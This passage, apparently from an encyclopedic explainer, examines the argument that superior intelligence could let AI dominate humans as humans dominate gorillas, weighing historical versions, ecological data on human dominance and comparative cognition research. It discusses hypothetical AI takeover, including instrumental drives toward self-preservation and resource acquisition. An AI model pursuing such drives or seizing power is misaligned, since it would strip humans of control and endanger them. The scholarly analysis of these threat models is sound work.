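# Human dominance of the planet, its roots in intelligence and technology, and whether technology has a ceiling

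## What is the argument from human dominance?

Humans have more power over other life on Earth than any other animal does. They are not especially strong or fast, and the usual explanation for their power is intelligence, together with the tools and knowledge that intelligent animals accumulate over time. Since the nineteenth century, a number of writers have argued that if intelligence gave humans this power, a machine with much more of it could gain similar power over humans.

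The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the worry its best-known name, the gorilla problem, in *Human Compatible* (2019). Some ten million years ago the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise to the line that led to humans, and the survival of gorillas now depends largely on what humans choose to do. Russell asks whether humans can keep their power and independence in a world with machines substantially more intelligent than they are.

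As a series of steps, the argument runs:

1. Humans dominate other large animals.
2. They do so through intelligence amplified by technology, not through strength.
3. Intelligence and technology well above today's human level are possible.
4. A system that had them could therefore gain power over humans comparable to the power humans have over other animals.

*Dominance* in this argument means a species' large share of resources and large effect on other species. It does not require deliberate control. For example, people made gorillas rare by seeking farmland, timber and meat, without intending to.

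*Intelligence* is the ability to reach goals across many kinds of problem by learning, predicting and planning. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gave a similar definition in his 2008 doctoral thesis. *Safe Superintelligence*, a chapter published by Manning, quotes it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Intelligence in this sense is separate from what a mind knows or owns. A child born thirty thousand years ago was probably about as intelligent as a child born today, but could not have built a radio because the necessary *technology* did not exist. Technology consists of tools, techniques and the knowledge needed to make and use them.

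A *superintelligence* is a system that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularized the term, allows for several forms. In his review of Bostrom, *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* (Scientific American, 2015), the neuroscientist Christof Koch describes a mind of higher quality, a team of Einstein-level geniuses, and a mind so fast that it arrives at general relativity in an hour, where Einstein took a decade. Humans dominate as billions of people with shared institutions, so a machine that can outthink each person separately can't necessarily outthink all of them together.

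### What kind of claim each step makes

Ecologists can measure how far humans dominate other large animals, though the result depends on the measure they use. The claim about causes is also empirical, but it is harder to test because there is only one case. Greater intelligence does not always bring dominance. Gorillas are surely more intelligent than antelopes but do not dominate them. A moderate edge in intelligence apparently makes little difference until it starts to produce technology, so the second step of the argument has to mention both. Anthropologists also disagree about how much of the amplification came from clever individuals and how much from knowledge that groups accumulated.

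The third step, a claim about what is possible, draws more on physics and computer science than on history. Koch saw no principle that would rule out an AI more intelligent than any living person.

The fourth step takes a pattern from relations between species and infers that it also holds between a species and its own artefacts. One can doubt this inference because gorillas did not design humans or control their food supply. The step also concludes only that a more capable system *could* take power; the four steps do not establish that it would, or that it would do anything bad with that power.

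### How the argument developed

Samuel Butler, then a young sheep farmer in New Zealand, wrote an early version of the argument, perhaps the first, in 1863. His letter to The Press, *Darwin Among the Machines*, described machines as a new kingdom of life that humans were breeding. He argued that people kept giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and that this power would do for machines what intellect had done for humans. Eventually, humans would be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. Butler expected the machines to be kind masters, since they would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. He then called for the immediate destruction of every machine, though it is hard to know how serious he was. Unlike most later versions, his argument depends very little on what machines want. Humans give up their supremacy gradually because each better machine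 suits them.

Alan Turing ended his 1951 radio lecture *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* by saying he expected machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel in which Butler had used his idea. Turing's second broadcast that year, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, gave a reason, which Butler had lacked, to believe that a machine could have the abilities of a mind. A digital computer is universal, meaning that with enough storage, enough speed and the right program, it can imitate any other calculating machine. If a brain is a machine whose behaviour one could in principle calculate, then a computer can imitate a brain.

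Turing himself pointed out weak spots in the argument. The physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum indeterminacy rules out any such calculation. The machine would probably have to be at least a hundred times as large as the computer at Manchester, and nobody knew how to write the program. Turing still thought the danger was real, and compared it with the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede humans. People have stopped worrying about that possibility because they have lived beside pigs and rats for so long without the animals growing much cleverer. Turing thought the danger from machines was closer, and expected that if they overtook humans at all, it would be within a thousand years.

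His wartime colleague I. J. Good added a mechanism he called an intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Humans, by contrast, never redesigned their own brains to widen their lead over gorillas. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so Good did not mean it purely as a warning.

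None of these three did much to defend the claim that human power comes from intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, defended it in a chapter for the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky 2008). He thought the word "intelligence" misleads people because it makes them picture a professor with a high IQ and no money, so they conclude that wealth, charm or a gun matters more. He answered that human intelligence produced guns and money, and that charm also comes from the brain. He wanted to compare species instead. Humans started without impressive claws, teeth or armour, and he argued that they beat lions and wolves by inventing a different kind of contest. He wrote that the whole distance from village idiot to Einstein fits into a small dot on a scale that runs from amoeba to human.

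The point about guns and money seems right. The claim about the dot is less secure, because the scale has no units. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses chess programs to show how much the choice of units matters. Their progress looks roughly linear in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, because Elo is the logarithm of those odds. Whether the gap between two minds counts as small may likewise depend on the units chosen.

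Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) makes the gorilla comparison in its preface. It credits humans with only a modest advantage in general intelligence, which compounded as each generation built on the work of the one before. If a modest advantage had such a large effect, a large one looks alarming. But the compounding took many people and a very long time, so the present gap in power between humans and gorillas exaggerates the gap in intelligence. Bostrom also gave a reason to expect that intelligence can exceed the human level. According to Brundage's summary in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), Bostrom regards humans as merely the dumbest animals capable of building a global community. If a species starts to build a civilisation soon after it becomes able to, its abilities at that point are little evidence of the most that is possible.

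Five years later, Russell gave the argument its name and presented it as an open problem rather than a forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) draw the most sweeping conclusion. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they hold that a superintelligence built on the current path would wipe out humanity and that the contest would not be close.

### The added assumption about goals

Getting from "could" to any such prediction requires a claim about what the system would try to do. Good recognized this early on. In a 1959 lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, he wrote that the outcome might be Utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In his later, better-known paper, he wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make only if it is "docile enough" to tell them how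 to control it. Koch also thinks the danger depends on a system's ultimate goals rather than its intelligence; a fairly stupid program in charge of nuclear missiles would be dangerous enough.

Bostrom fills this gap with two theses, which Brundage sets out. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. An agent as clever as Einstein could, in principle, devote its life to counting blades of grass. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, including self-preservation and resources. Omohundro (2008) had already described drives toward self-protection and resource acquisition in AI systems. Together, the two theses imply that an agent could endanger people without malice. The grass-counting agent might simply have a use for their land,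 which is roughly how humans came to endanger gorillas.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a more formal reason for separating ability from goals. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to their book, they divide the work of intelligence into predicting the world and steering it toward some outcome. Prediction has an objective standard. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability *p* and announces *q*, and suppose the score is log *q* if it rains and log(1 − *q*) if it does not. The expected score is

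*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*),

which is highest when *q* = *p*. So honest forecasts do best, and forecasters who have the same information and keep improving will tend to converge on the same numbers. Steering has no such standard. Two equally skilled generals can fight for opposite sides. More training on prediction therefore tends to correct a system's errors about the world, while nothing comparable corrects its aims.

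This is good evidence that intelligence does not guarantee benevolence. It does not show that an actual system will have bad aims, since developers also work on those aims and might succeed in making them good. In a 2016 reply to Yudkowsky on the website Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that AIs not being automatically nice is a flimsy reason for worry, because no creature is automatically nice, humans included. The argument works only if AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. Caplan found this plausible only because governments would build such systems on purpose, and he thought this no scarier than the governments themselves.

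Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their conclusion needs more than the comparison with other animals. Another page of the supplement, *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, lists what the book sets out to establish separately:

- superintelligent machines would pursue ends of their own;
- those ends would not be what any human intended;
- the machines would achieve them better by taking resources that people need to live;
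- they could build their own infrastructure and quickly make the world uninhabitable.

A reader can accept all four steps of the argument from human dominance and still reject any item on this list. The disagreement with Caplan is mostly over the second and third items, which concern whether a very capable system pursuing a slightly wrong aim is enough for disaster. Butler's route to machine supremacy requires none of these items, only that people keep finding it convenient to hand things over to machines, but its outcome is much milder.

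### Three questions about a ceiling

The claim that intelligence and technology can go far beyond the present human level often meets the reply that there must be a ceiling somewhere. There very probably is. But "is there a ceiling?" runs three questions together:

- Does a hard limit exist, meaning a bound set by physics, mathematics or logic that no effort can pass?
- If it does, how far above the present level is it?
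- Will progress stall before it gets there?

The speed of light is a hard limit on travel, but it is more than a thousand times the speed of the fastest spacecraft, so engineers can infer almost nothing from it about the next century of rockets. Mathematical limits can matter even less than they first appear to. Yudkowsky gives the example of a theorem that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program performs, say, multiplication. Chip makers still produce reliable multipliers because they choose designs they can understand rather than work with arbitrary programs.

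A technology reaches a practical plateau when progress slows or stops short of any hard limit because further gains cost too much. Ordinary airliners, for example, still cruise at about the speed they reached in the 1960s. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound until 2003, so faster flight is physically possible, but fuel, noise and ticket prices keep ordinary airliners slower.

Past growth is a poor guide to where a ceiling of either kind lies. Ord uses the standard equation for growth that levels off. If *A* is the level of some capability, *k* its initial growth rate and *K* the ceiling, then

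d*A*/d*t* = *kA* − *kA*²/*K*.

Dividing by *A* gives a proportional growth rate of *k*(1 − *A*/*K*). When *A* is a hundredth of *K*, growth is still at 99 percent of its unhindered rate, although fewer than seven doublings remain. Someone watching from inside could hardly distinguish this ceiling from one a million times higher. The equation is the same whether a law of physics or a lack of money sets *K*.

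Ord's list of places where AI progress might level off includes both hard limits and limits of particular technologies. The hard limit is that even a perfect reasoner would still have to run experiments and could not predict some chaotic systems. But progress might stop much earlier, at the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, or because there is too little training data on some subjects. A different material or a different kind of algorithm might get past those earlier limits.

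Bostrom calls the end point of technological progress *technological maturity*, meaning capabilities close to the most that is physically attainable. He does not assume humanity will reach it, since he counts permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches maturity, among the possible catastrophes.

The third step of the argument from human dominance requires only that capabilities well above the present human level be possible and that some of them be reachable, not that technology reach maturity. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017) addresses these requirements separately, first how much more capable than humans AIs can become, and then how much time and how many resources that would take. A low hard limit would defeat the argument because it would apply to machines as well as people. A practical plateau is less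 decisive because it depends on what research costs and who is doing it. A faster or cheaper researcher might continue past the level at which human researchers give up.

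## How far does human dominance reach?

The argument's first step, that humans dominate other large animals, is the easiest to check with numbers. Ecologists have compared humans with other species by the weight of their bodies, how far they travel, the weight of what people have made, and the share of plant growth people take. Humans are far ahead on some of these measures and count for very little on others.

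### Mammals by weight

The *biomass* of a group is the total weight of its living members. It allows a fairer comparison between species than a head count, which would mostly count small animals. Greenspoon and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals together. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals have fallen to about 60 million tonnes, according to *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), published by the lead researchers' own institute, the Weizmann Institute of Science. The paper's abstract gives a more cautious figure, a fall of more than half.

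Most of the lost weight was at sea, where whales and other marine mammals fell from about 130 million tonnes to 40 million, largely because of industrial hunting in the mid-twentieth century. Only about 2 percent of marine mammal species died out over the same period, so a list of extinctions would miss most of the decline. In 1850, African elephants alone weighed about as much as all wild land mammals do today.

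Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) explains that researchers estimated human biomass at 398 million tonnes by multiplying 7.95 billion people by an average of 50 kilograms, children included. For livestock, they multiplied national headcounts by typical weights in each region. Wild mammals are much harder to estimate because global population estimates exist for only about 6 percent of land mammal species, though these include most of the ones that matter for the total. Researchers use a statistical model to estimate the rest. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (2023) used this method to estimate the biomass of all wild land mammals at about 20 million tonnes, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 13 to 38 million.

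In *Total population reports are ill-suited for global biomass estimation of wild animals*, Santini, Berzaghi and Bénitez-López (2024) objected that the population totals came from inconsistent sources and that the true uncertainty was larger. They preferred to fit models to field measurements of population density, correcting for environment, evolutionary relatedness and differences in sampling. Their approach gave about 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. In *Reply to Santini et al*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) answered that ten large, closely monitored species made up about 85 percent of that weight, and that the implied numbers were absurd, with twenty eastern grey kangaroos for every person in Australia and ten times as many blue wildebeest as experts count. Biologists tend to study animals where they are plentiful, so applying those densities to a species' whole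 range inflates the total.

The reply is persuasive about large animals but less so about the thousands of small species that nobody counts. The dispute hardly affects the question of dominance, because even if wild mammals weighed 55 million tonnes on land and 40 million at sea, they would make up only about 8 percent of all mammals by weight, compared with the 5 percent that Our World in Data reports.

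The disagreement about the distant past is larger. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) uses an estimate by the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky that corresponds to about 120 million tonnes of wild land mammals before the prehistoric extinctions of large animals. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* (Manzano, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) reads Barnosky's figure as about 200 million tonnes and estimates the true figure at 700 to 800 million. It assumes that 62 million square kilometres of open, grazed country held ten tonnes of plant-eating animals per square kilometre, a density it finds in parts of East Africa and in records of the American bison. Adding one tonne per square kilometre for most of the remaining land gives about 700 million tonnes. A separate estimate, which Smith and colleagues based on methane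 in ancient ice, is about 800 million.

The ten-tonne assumption is open to the same objection as the kangaroos, since well-studied herds are often unusually dense. At seven tonnes, close to the average for the more productive protected areas in Africa, the total would be about 500 million tonnes. A higher baseline makes today's total weight of mammals look less unnatural, because people and livestock have partly replaced wild herds rather than added to them. But it also means that wild land mammals, now down to some 20 million tonnes, have declined much more steeply.

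### Movement

Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2025), in *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*, multiply the weight of each group by the distance its members travel in a year. Wild land mammals other than bats weigh about 0.02 billion tonnes (gigatonnes, Gt) and travel about 4 kilometres a day on average, which gives

0.02 Gt × 4 km × 365 ≈ 30 Gt km a year.

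Human movement comes to about 4,000 Gt km, with a range of 3,400 to 7,000. This is about 40 times the best estimate for all wild land mammals, birds and arthropods (insects, spiders, crustaceans and their relatives) combined. Cars and motorcycles account for about 65 percent of human movement, and aeroplanes for another 10 percent. Walking alone comes to about 600 Gt km, compared with roughly 100 for the wild land animals, but this lead is less certain because the upper bound for those animals is about 700. Total human movement exceeds even that upper bound.

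Marine animals, however, move about 30,000 Gt km a year, more than seven times as much as people. That is down from about 80,000 in 1850, mostly because of fishing and whaling. The current estimate could be wrong by a factor of about five, and at the low end, marine animals would move roughly as much as people. The 1850 figure is even less certain, partly because one of its sources, *The global ocean size spectrum from bacteria to whales*, had no information on the past numbers of 47 marine mammal species and assumed that those numbers had not changed.

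These figures count only living bodies. The world's passenger vehicles, without their passengers, add 40,000 Gt km, and ships carry more than 100,000 Gt km of freight. With machines and cargo included, human movement also exceeds that of marine animals. There is a good case for including them, since the argument is about intelligence amplified by technology.

### Materials and plant growth

Elhacham and colleagues (2020) compared the mass of everything people have made and still use with the dry mass of all living things. *The potential of CO2-based production cycles in biotechnology* reports that the two were about equal in 2020, at some 1.1 trillion tonnes. Most of the human-made mass is concrete, gravel, bricks and asphalt. According to *The mother of all battles*, a paper on viruses that describes the same study, human-made mass was only 3 percent of living mass in the early 1900s. Each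 week, people now add a mass roughly equal to the body weight of everyone alive.

The date of the crossing leaves out the water in living things, and counting it would make the date years later. The date also depends on past losses of plants, whose total mass is about half what it was before civilisation, according to estimates that Bar-On and colleagues cite. The comparison shows how much matter people can move and shape. It is weaker evidence about other species, since a tonne of gravel affects them only through the land it covers and the quarry it came from.

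Plant growth is closer to what dominance means in this argument, because almost all land animals live on plants or on animals that eat plants. Krausmann, Erb and colleagues (2013), in *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century*, estimate the human share as

(plant matter people harvest or burn + growth lost through land use) ÷ growth without any land use.

The second term covers cases such as a car park where a forest would have grown. The denominator comes from a computer model of natural vegetation because nobody can observe it directly. On this measure, the human share rose from 13 percent in 1910 to 25 percent in 2005.

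A later study by some of the same researchers, *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025), puts the share lower, at 19 percent in 2020, ranging from 13 percent in Russia and Central Asia to 36 percent in Europe. This does not mean that the share fell after 2005, because the methods differ. For example, the newer study uses the lower of two estimates of how much cattle eat, while earlier work used the higher. An older estimate by Vitousek and colleagues, cited in *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss*, was about a third. Humans therefore take roughly a fifth to a third of the growth of land plants, depending on the definition and the assumptions.

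The human share of plant growth has risen much more slowly than human power. Between 1910 and 2005, population almost quadrupled and economic output grew about seventeenfold, while the share only doubled. Krausmann and colleagues attribute most of the gain in efficiency to higher crop yields. In Asia, irrigation and fertiliser have pushed growth on cropland above the level natural vegetation would reach. Better technology therefore doesn't lead to a proportionally larger claim on land, although the claim still grew in this case.

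### Where humans are a small part of life

By weight of carbon, which leaves out differences in water content, humans are about 0.01 percent of life on Earth. These are the estimates of Bar-On and colleagues:

| Group | Carbon (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Plants | 450 |
| Bacteria | 70 |
| Fungi | 12 |
| All animals | 2 |
| Marine arthropods | 1 |
| Fish | 0.7 |
| Land arthropods | 0.2 |
| Livestock | 0.1 |
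| Humans | 0.06 |
| Wild mammals | 0.007 |
| All life | 550 |

One species of Antarctic krill, at about 0.05 billion tonnes, weighs nearly as much as humanity, and so do the world's termites. The estimate for plants is fairly reliable, but the one for bacteria could be off by a factor of ten. About 90 percent of bacterial mass lies deep underground, where some cells take thousands of years to replace themselves. Even excluding wood and these deep bacteria, plants and microbes outweigh people by a factor of more than a thousand.

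Weight is a poor guide to a species' influence. Humans make up 0.01 percent of life by weight but have roughly halved the mass of plants. Weight also doesn't show which of two species has power over the other. Cattle make up 38 percent of all mammals by weight and humans 36 percent, but there are so many cattle because people breed them, and people decide when they die.

Microbes and plants differ from cattle because people depend on them far more than most of them depend on people. Human dominance is very strong over large animals and weak or absent over much of the rest of life.

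### Effect without control

A species can greatly affect others without being able to bring about the effects it wants. Much of the human impact on the planet has been of this kind. Nobody set out to warm the climate, and governments have found it hard to stop the warming. According to *Circling the drain*, biologists have recorded just under 700 vertebrate species as extinct, or extinct in the wild, over the last 520 years, and many more small animals must have disappeared unnoticed. Recent extinctions have run at 100 to 1,000 times the natural background rate, and habitat loss has been a major contributor. People intended few of these losses, and even whalers did not want whales to run out.

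People have had mixed results when deliberately trying to get rid of other species. They have eradicated only two infectious diseases worldwide. Smallpox was a good target because the virus lived only in humans, its rash made cases easy to find, and one vaccination protected people for years. The World Health Organization (WHO) intensified its campaign in 1967, the last natural case occurred in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Rinderpest, a cattle plague, followed in 2011, also with the help of an effective vaccine.

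Other campaigns failed or remain unfinished. The WHO launched a programme to eradicate malaria in 1955 and gave up the goal in 1969, after mosquitoes had evolved resistance to the insecticide DDT and money had run short. Malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year. The campaign against polio began in 1988 and was still unfinished in 2025. In 1950 Australia released a virus that killed most of its rabbits within a few years, but the survivors bred a more resistant population. By 2006 the United States and its neighbours had used sterile males to drive the screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat living flesh, back to Panama. The fly broke out again in 2023 and reached Mexico the next year.

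Pests are easier to control locally than worldwide. A charity cleared South Georgia of rats by dropping poisoned bait from helicopters, and declared the island rat-free in 2018. But rats and mosquitoes persist worldwide, partly because people accidentally help them. Cities provide rats with food and shelter, and some mosquitoes breed in any container that collects rainwater. Faster transport of people, animals and goods also makes diseases and their carriers more likely to spread, as *Environmental changes and the emergence of zoonoses* points out.

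These failures don't all show a lack of ability. No government has made a serious attempt to exterminate every rat or mosquito, and most species of mosquito do people little harm. Still, the difficult targets, unlike whales, elephants and gorillas, are small, numerous and quick to breed, so they hide easily and evolve resistance to whatever people use against them.

### The kind of dominance the argument needs

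The argument from human dominance needs only the weaker sense of dominance, having a large effect, which was enough to endanger gorillas. To hold a comparable position over people, a more capable system would have to take a large share of the resources they live on or change their surroundings faster than they could adapt. It would not need to manage the planet well, understand all the consequences of its actions, or control bacteria. The measures on which humans are a small part of life therefore do not refute the argument's first step.

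Some conclusions do need control, such as the prediction that a superintelligence could remove every human on purpose or run the world exactly as it liked. The general human record only partly supports these conclusions. People have greatly reduced the number of wild mammals, but most of the species survive, and deliberate attempts at eradication have often failed. The support is stronger for large animals. Humans could almost certainly exterminate gorillas if they decided to, and they nearly exterminated some whale species without trying to.

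Humans are large and breed slowly, so they are more like gorillas than mosquitoes. But there are eight billion of them, spread across every continent, and they can invent a response to a threat within months, whereas a mosquito population needs a useful mutation to adapt.

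## Does individual human intelligence explain it?

The *cognitive niche* hypothesis is the best-known attempt to explain human success by the power of individual minds. It holds that humans succeed by reasoning out, within a lifetime, how to exploit their surroundings. Speed is central to the hypothesis, because people can invent a new trap in a day, while the animals they hunt usually need many generations to evolve a defence. The anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed the hypothesis in 1987, and Pinker (2010) defends it in detail in *The Cognitive Niche*.

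### Reasoning against evolved defences

The hypothesis starts from the fact that nearly everything an animal eats, apart from fruit, is part of an organism that would do better to keep it. Prey therefore evolve speed, stealth or armour, and plants evolve poisons. The animals that eat them evolve countermeasures, such as a liver that breaks down the poisons. Both sides improve slowly because they depend on mutation and natural selection.

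Human hunters can adapt faster than their prey because they can reason about cause and effect before they act. Suppose a hunter knows that deer take the same path to water every evening and digs a pit there. If the pit fails, he can dig a better one the next day. Individual deer may learn to avoid the spot, but they cannot predict the next trap, and the species needs many generations to evolve a defence. Plants are just as vulnerable, because soaking, cooking or fermenting can remove a toxin that took a very long time to evolve.

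Pinker's main example is an armadillo hunt that the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon watched among the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon rainforest. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by the insects over its entrance. They fill it with smoke from old termite nests, seal the other exits where smoke escapes, and listen to the ground for movement. Once, they dug several holes and missed each time. One man then knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened for the knot. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo at once.

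The vine trick is a good example of reasoning on the spot. The smoke and the insects look more like inherited knowledge, and Pinker himself says the hunters combined the two. The story shows that both were useful but not which mattered more.

### What language and cooperation add

Without language, much of what a clever hunter discovered would die with him. Pinker points out that knowledge is unusually easy to share, because someone who explains how to catch fish still knows how to do it afterwards. The giver therefore loses little by sharing advice that may help the receiver a great deal, which makes advice ideal for trading favours with people outside the family. Grammar greatly extends what people can trade. With about ten choices at each position in a sentence, a speaker can form about 10²⁰ sentences of twenty words, enough to describe a trap that nobody has described before.

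Language depends on cooperation, since people gain little by sharing information with enemies. Pinker argues that know-how, language and cooperation each made the other two more valuable, so an improvement in one strengthened natural selection for the others.

Large brains, however, use a lot of energy and make birth dangerous, so most species do better without them. Pinker suggests that human ancestors benefited more from large brains because they already walked upright and had their hands free to make the tools they thought of. Eating meat and living in groups may have helped too. He cites comparisons in which more intelligent species tend to live in larger groups, but *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* (Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues, 2025) describes the evidence for such links as mixed. Companions can reduce an animal's need to think, for instance by warning it of predators, and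 woodpeckers that live in large, stable groups have smaller brains than other woodpeckers.

The hypothesis has to explain science as well as hunting, because much of present human power depends on science. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought that it could not have produced minds capable of mathematics and philosophy, and concluded that a higher intelligence had intervened. Pinker answers that people reuse concepts that evolved for simpler purposes. In English, for example, a messenger can go from Paris to Istanbul, an inheritance can go to Fred, and a meeting can go from three o'clock to four. A mind that can reason about position and force can, by analogy, reason about variables and causes.

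People do this badly without teaching, though. Pinker notes that untaught ideas about motion are closer to a medieval theory, in which a thrown object carries an inner push, than to Newton's. A few people invented the parts of modern science, and everyone else had to learn them. His answer explains how a hunter's brain can do physics, but it implies that physics itself came mostly from the accumulation of ideas.

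### Children and apes on the same tests

If humans owe their dominance to better individual reasoning, they should reason better than other apes even before they have absorbed much from their culture. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested something close to this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia. The chimpanzees were 10 years old on average and the orangutans 6.

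Ten tasks were about the physical world and covered tracking hidden objects, comparing quantities and understanding causes. The other six were social and covered learning from others, communicating with them and working out what they saw and intended. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led by similar margins on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues think humans evolved special skills for learning from a group, so they expected the children to lead only on the social tasks.

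The table gives the percentage of correct responses overall and on some of the tasks.

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Choosing the cup that rattles | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Finding food from another's cues | 84 | 63 | 65 |
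| Grasping what someone tried to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

The children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, but the children led by 38 percentage points on the social ones. Much of that lead comes from copying, which counts for a third of the social score although it was tested in only three trials. Without copying, the lead shrinks to 20 points.

The details of the physical tasks make the tie less damaging to the cognitive niche hypothesis. Children did better than chimpanzees on three of the four tasks about causes, and did worse only on the stick task, where they had a single chance to use the stick. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctive human ability might be understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as a special case, which would be close to what Pinker's argument requires. The children's age also matters. Human adults would easily outscore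 chimpanzees on all these tasks, and testing children only up to two and a half cannot show how much of the later improvement comes from a maturing brain and how much from teaching.

De Waal, Boesch and colleagues (2008), in *Comparing social skills of children and apes*, objected that humans had tested both the children and the apes, so only the apes had to deal with another species. Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated this objection, writing that in earlier studies with the same social tasks, apes did about equally well with a human partner and with one of their own species. The apes in Herrmann's study also approached unfamiliar people and objects more boldly than the children did.

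Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object more broadly that the children and apes differed in more than species. The children came from homes where people pointed things out to them every day, and the apes did not. The groups also differed in age, recruitment and test procedure, so a gap in scores need not come from evolution. In an earlier study of whether apes and children could follow a pointing finger to hidden food, the average ape did worse than the children, but the two apes that had grown up in human surroundings did about as well. This is a very small sample, but those two apes had the upbringing closest to a child's.

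Losing their mothers is a less likely reason for the sanctuary apes' low social scores. *Psychological Health of Orphan Bonobos and Chimpanzees in African Sanctuaries* compared orphaned and mother-reared apes, and the orphans did as well on social tasks but worse on physical ones. However, each group had at most 14 animals, so the study could easily have missed a small effect.

These objections weaken the social result more than the physical one. Apart from age, nearly every difference between the groups favoured the children, yet they still did not beat the chimpanzees on the physical tasks. Humans therefore probably do not start life with a large lead in every kind of reasoning.

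### Reasoning and planning in other animals

Other species have since taken the same tests, and their scores don't closely follow brain size. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 13 macaques and 5 baboons. The chimpanzees had outscored the macaques only on spatial tasks and tool use, and on none of the social tasks, although chimpanzee brains are several times larger. Ravens, whose brains weigh about 15 grams, do about as well as great apes, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. Either brain size matters less than it seems to, or the tests are too crude to measure what larger brains are good for. Schmitt and colleagues suspect that the tests underestimate differences between species because their designers had human skills in mind.

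Some animals plan ahead. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* reports that chimpanzees seem to build their night nests towards the tree where they will feed the next morning. They also look towards where another individual wrongly believes an object is, which suggests some grasp of false beliefs. In the crow family, scrub jays store food in places where they have learned to expect no breakfast, and New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs.

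It is harder to establish whether such animals understand why their methods work. Seed and Tomasello (2010) find more controversy about primates' understanding of causes than about their ability to track objects. When Herrmann and colleagues shook two cups, one of which held food, the chimpanzees chose the rattling cup 61 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. A hunter who uses smoke to find a burrow's other exits similarly infers a hidden cause from its effect, but through a longer chain of reasoning. Individual steps of human reasoning have parallels in other animals, but no other species is known to combine so many of them for so many purposes.

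### Brains and neurons

Neuron counts are another measure of how unusual humans are. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a method that turns brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, so that researchers can count a small sample and scale up. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that the average human brain has about 86 billion neurons, with about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer heavily involved in language and planning. The cortical figure is uncertain. Three studies found averages of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion, and in each study some people had at least twice as many cortical neurons as others.

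Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees or gorillas, whose whole brains contain an estimated 28 billion and 33 billion respectively, according to *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?* Elephants have even more than humans. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, but 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement. The rest of the brain had only about 6 billion, fewer than most people have in the cortex alone.

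*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* finds that the human brain has an exceptional number of neurons, but that the ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons elsewhere is ordinary for a primate. This suggests that evolution enlarged an existing design rather than producing a new one. Nobody knows how ability grows with the number of neurons, so the threefold difference in neurons between humans and chimpanzees does not show how much more intelligent humans are.

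The same paper suggests that human ancestors could support so many neurons because they overcame a limit on the energy they got from food. Cooking is a leading explanation for how they did so. If it is correct, a technology helped produce the human brain, which makes technology a cause of human intelligence as well as a result of it.

### The long delay

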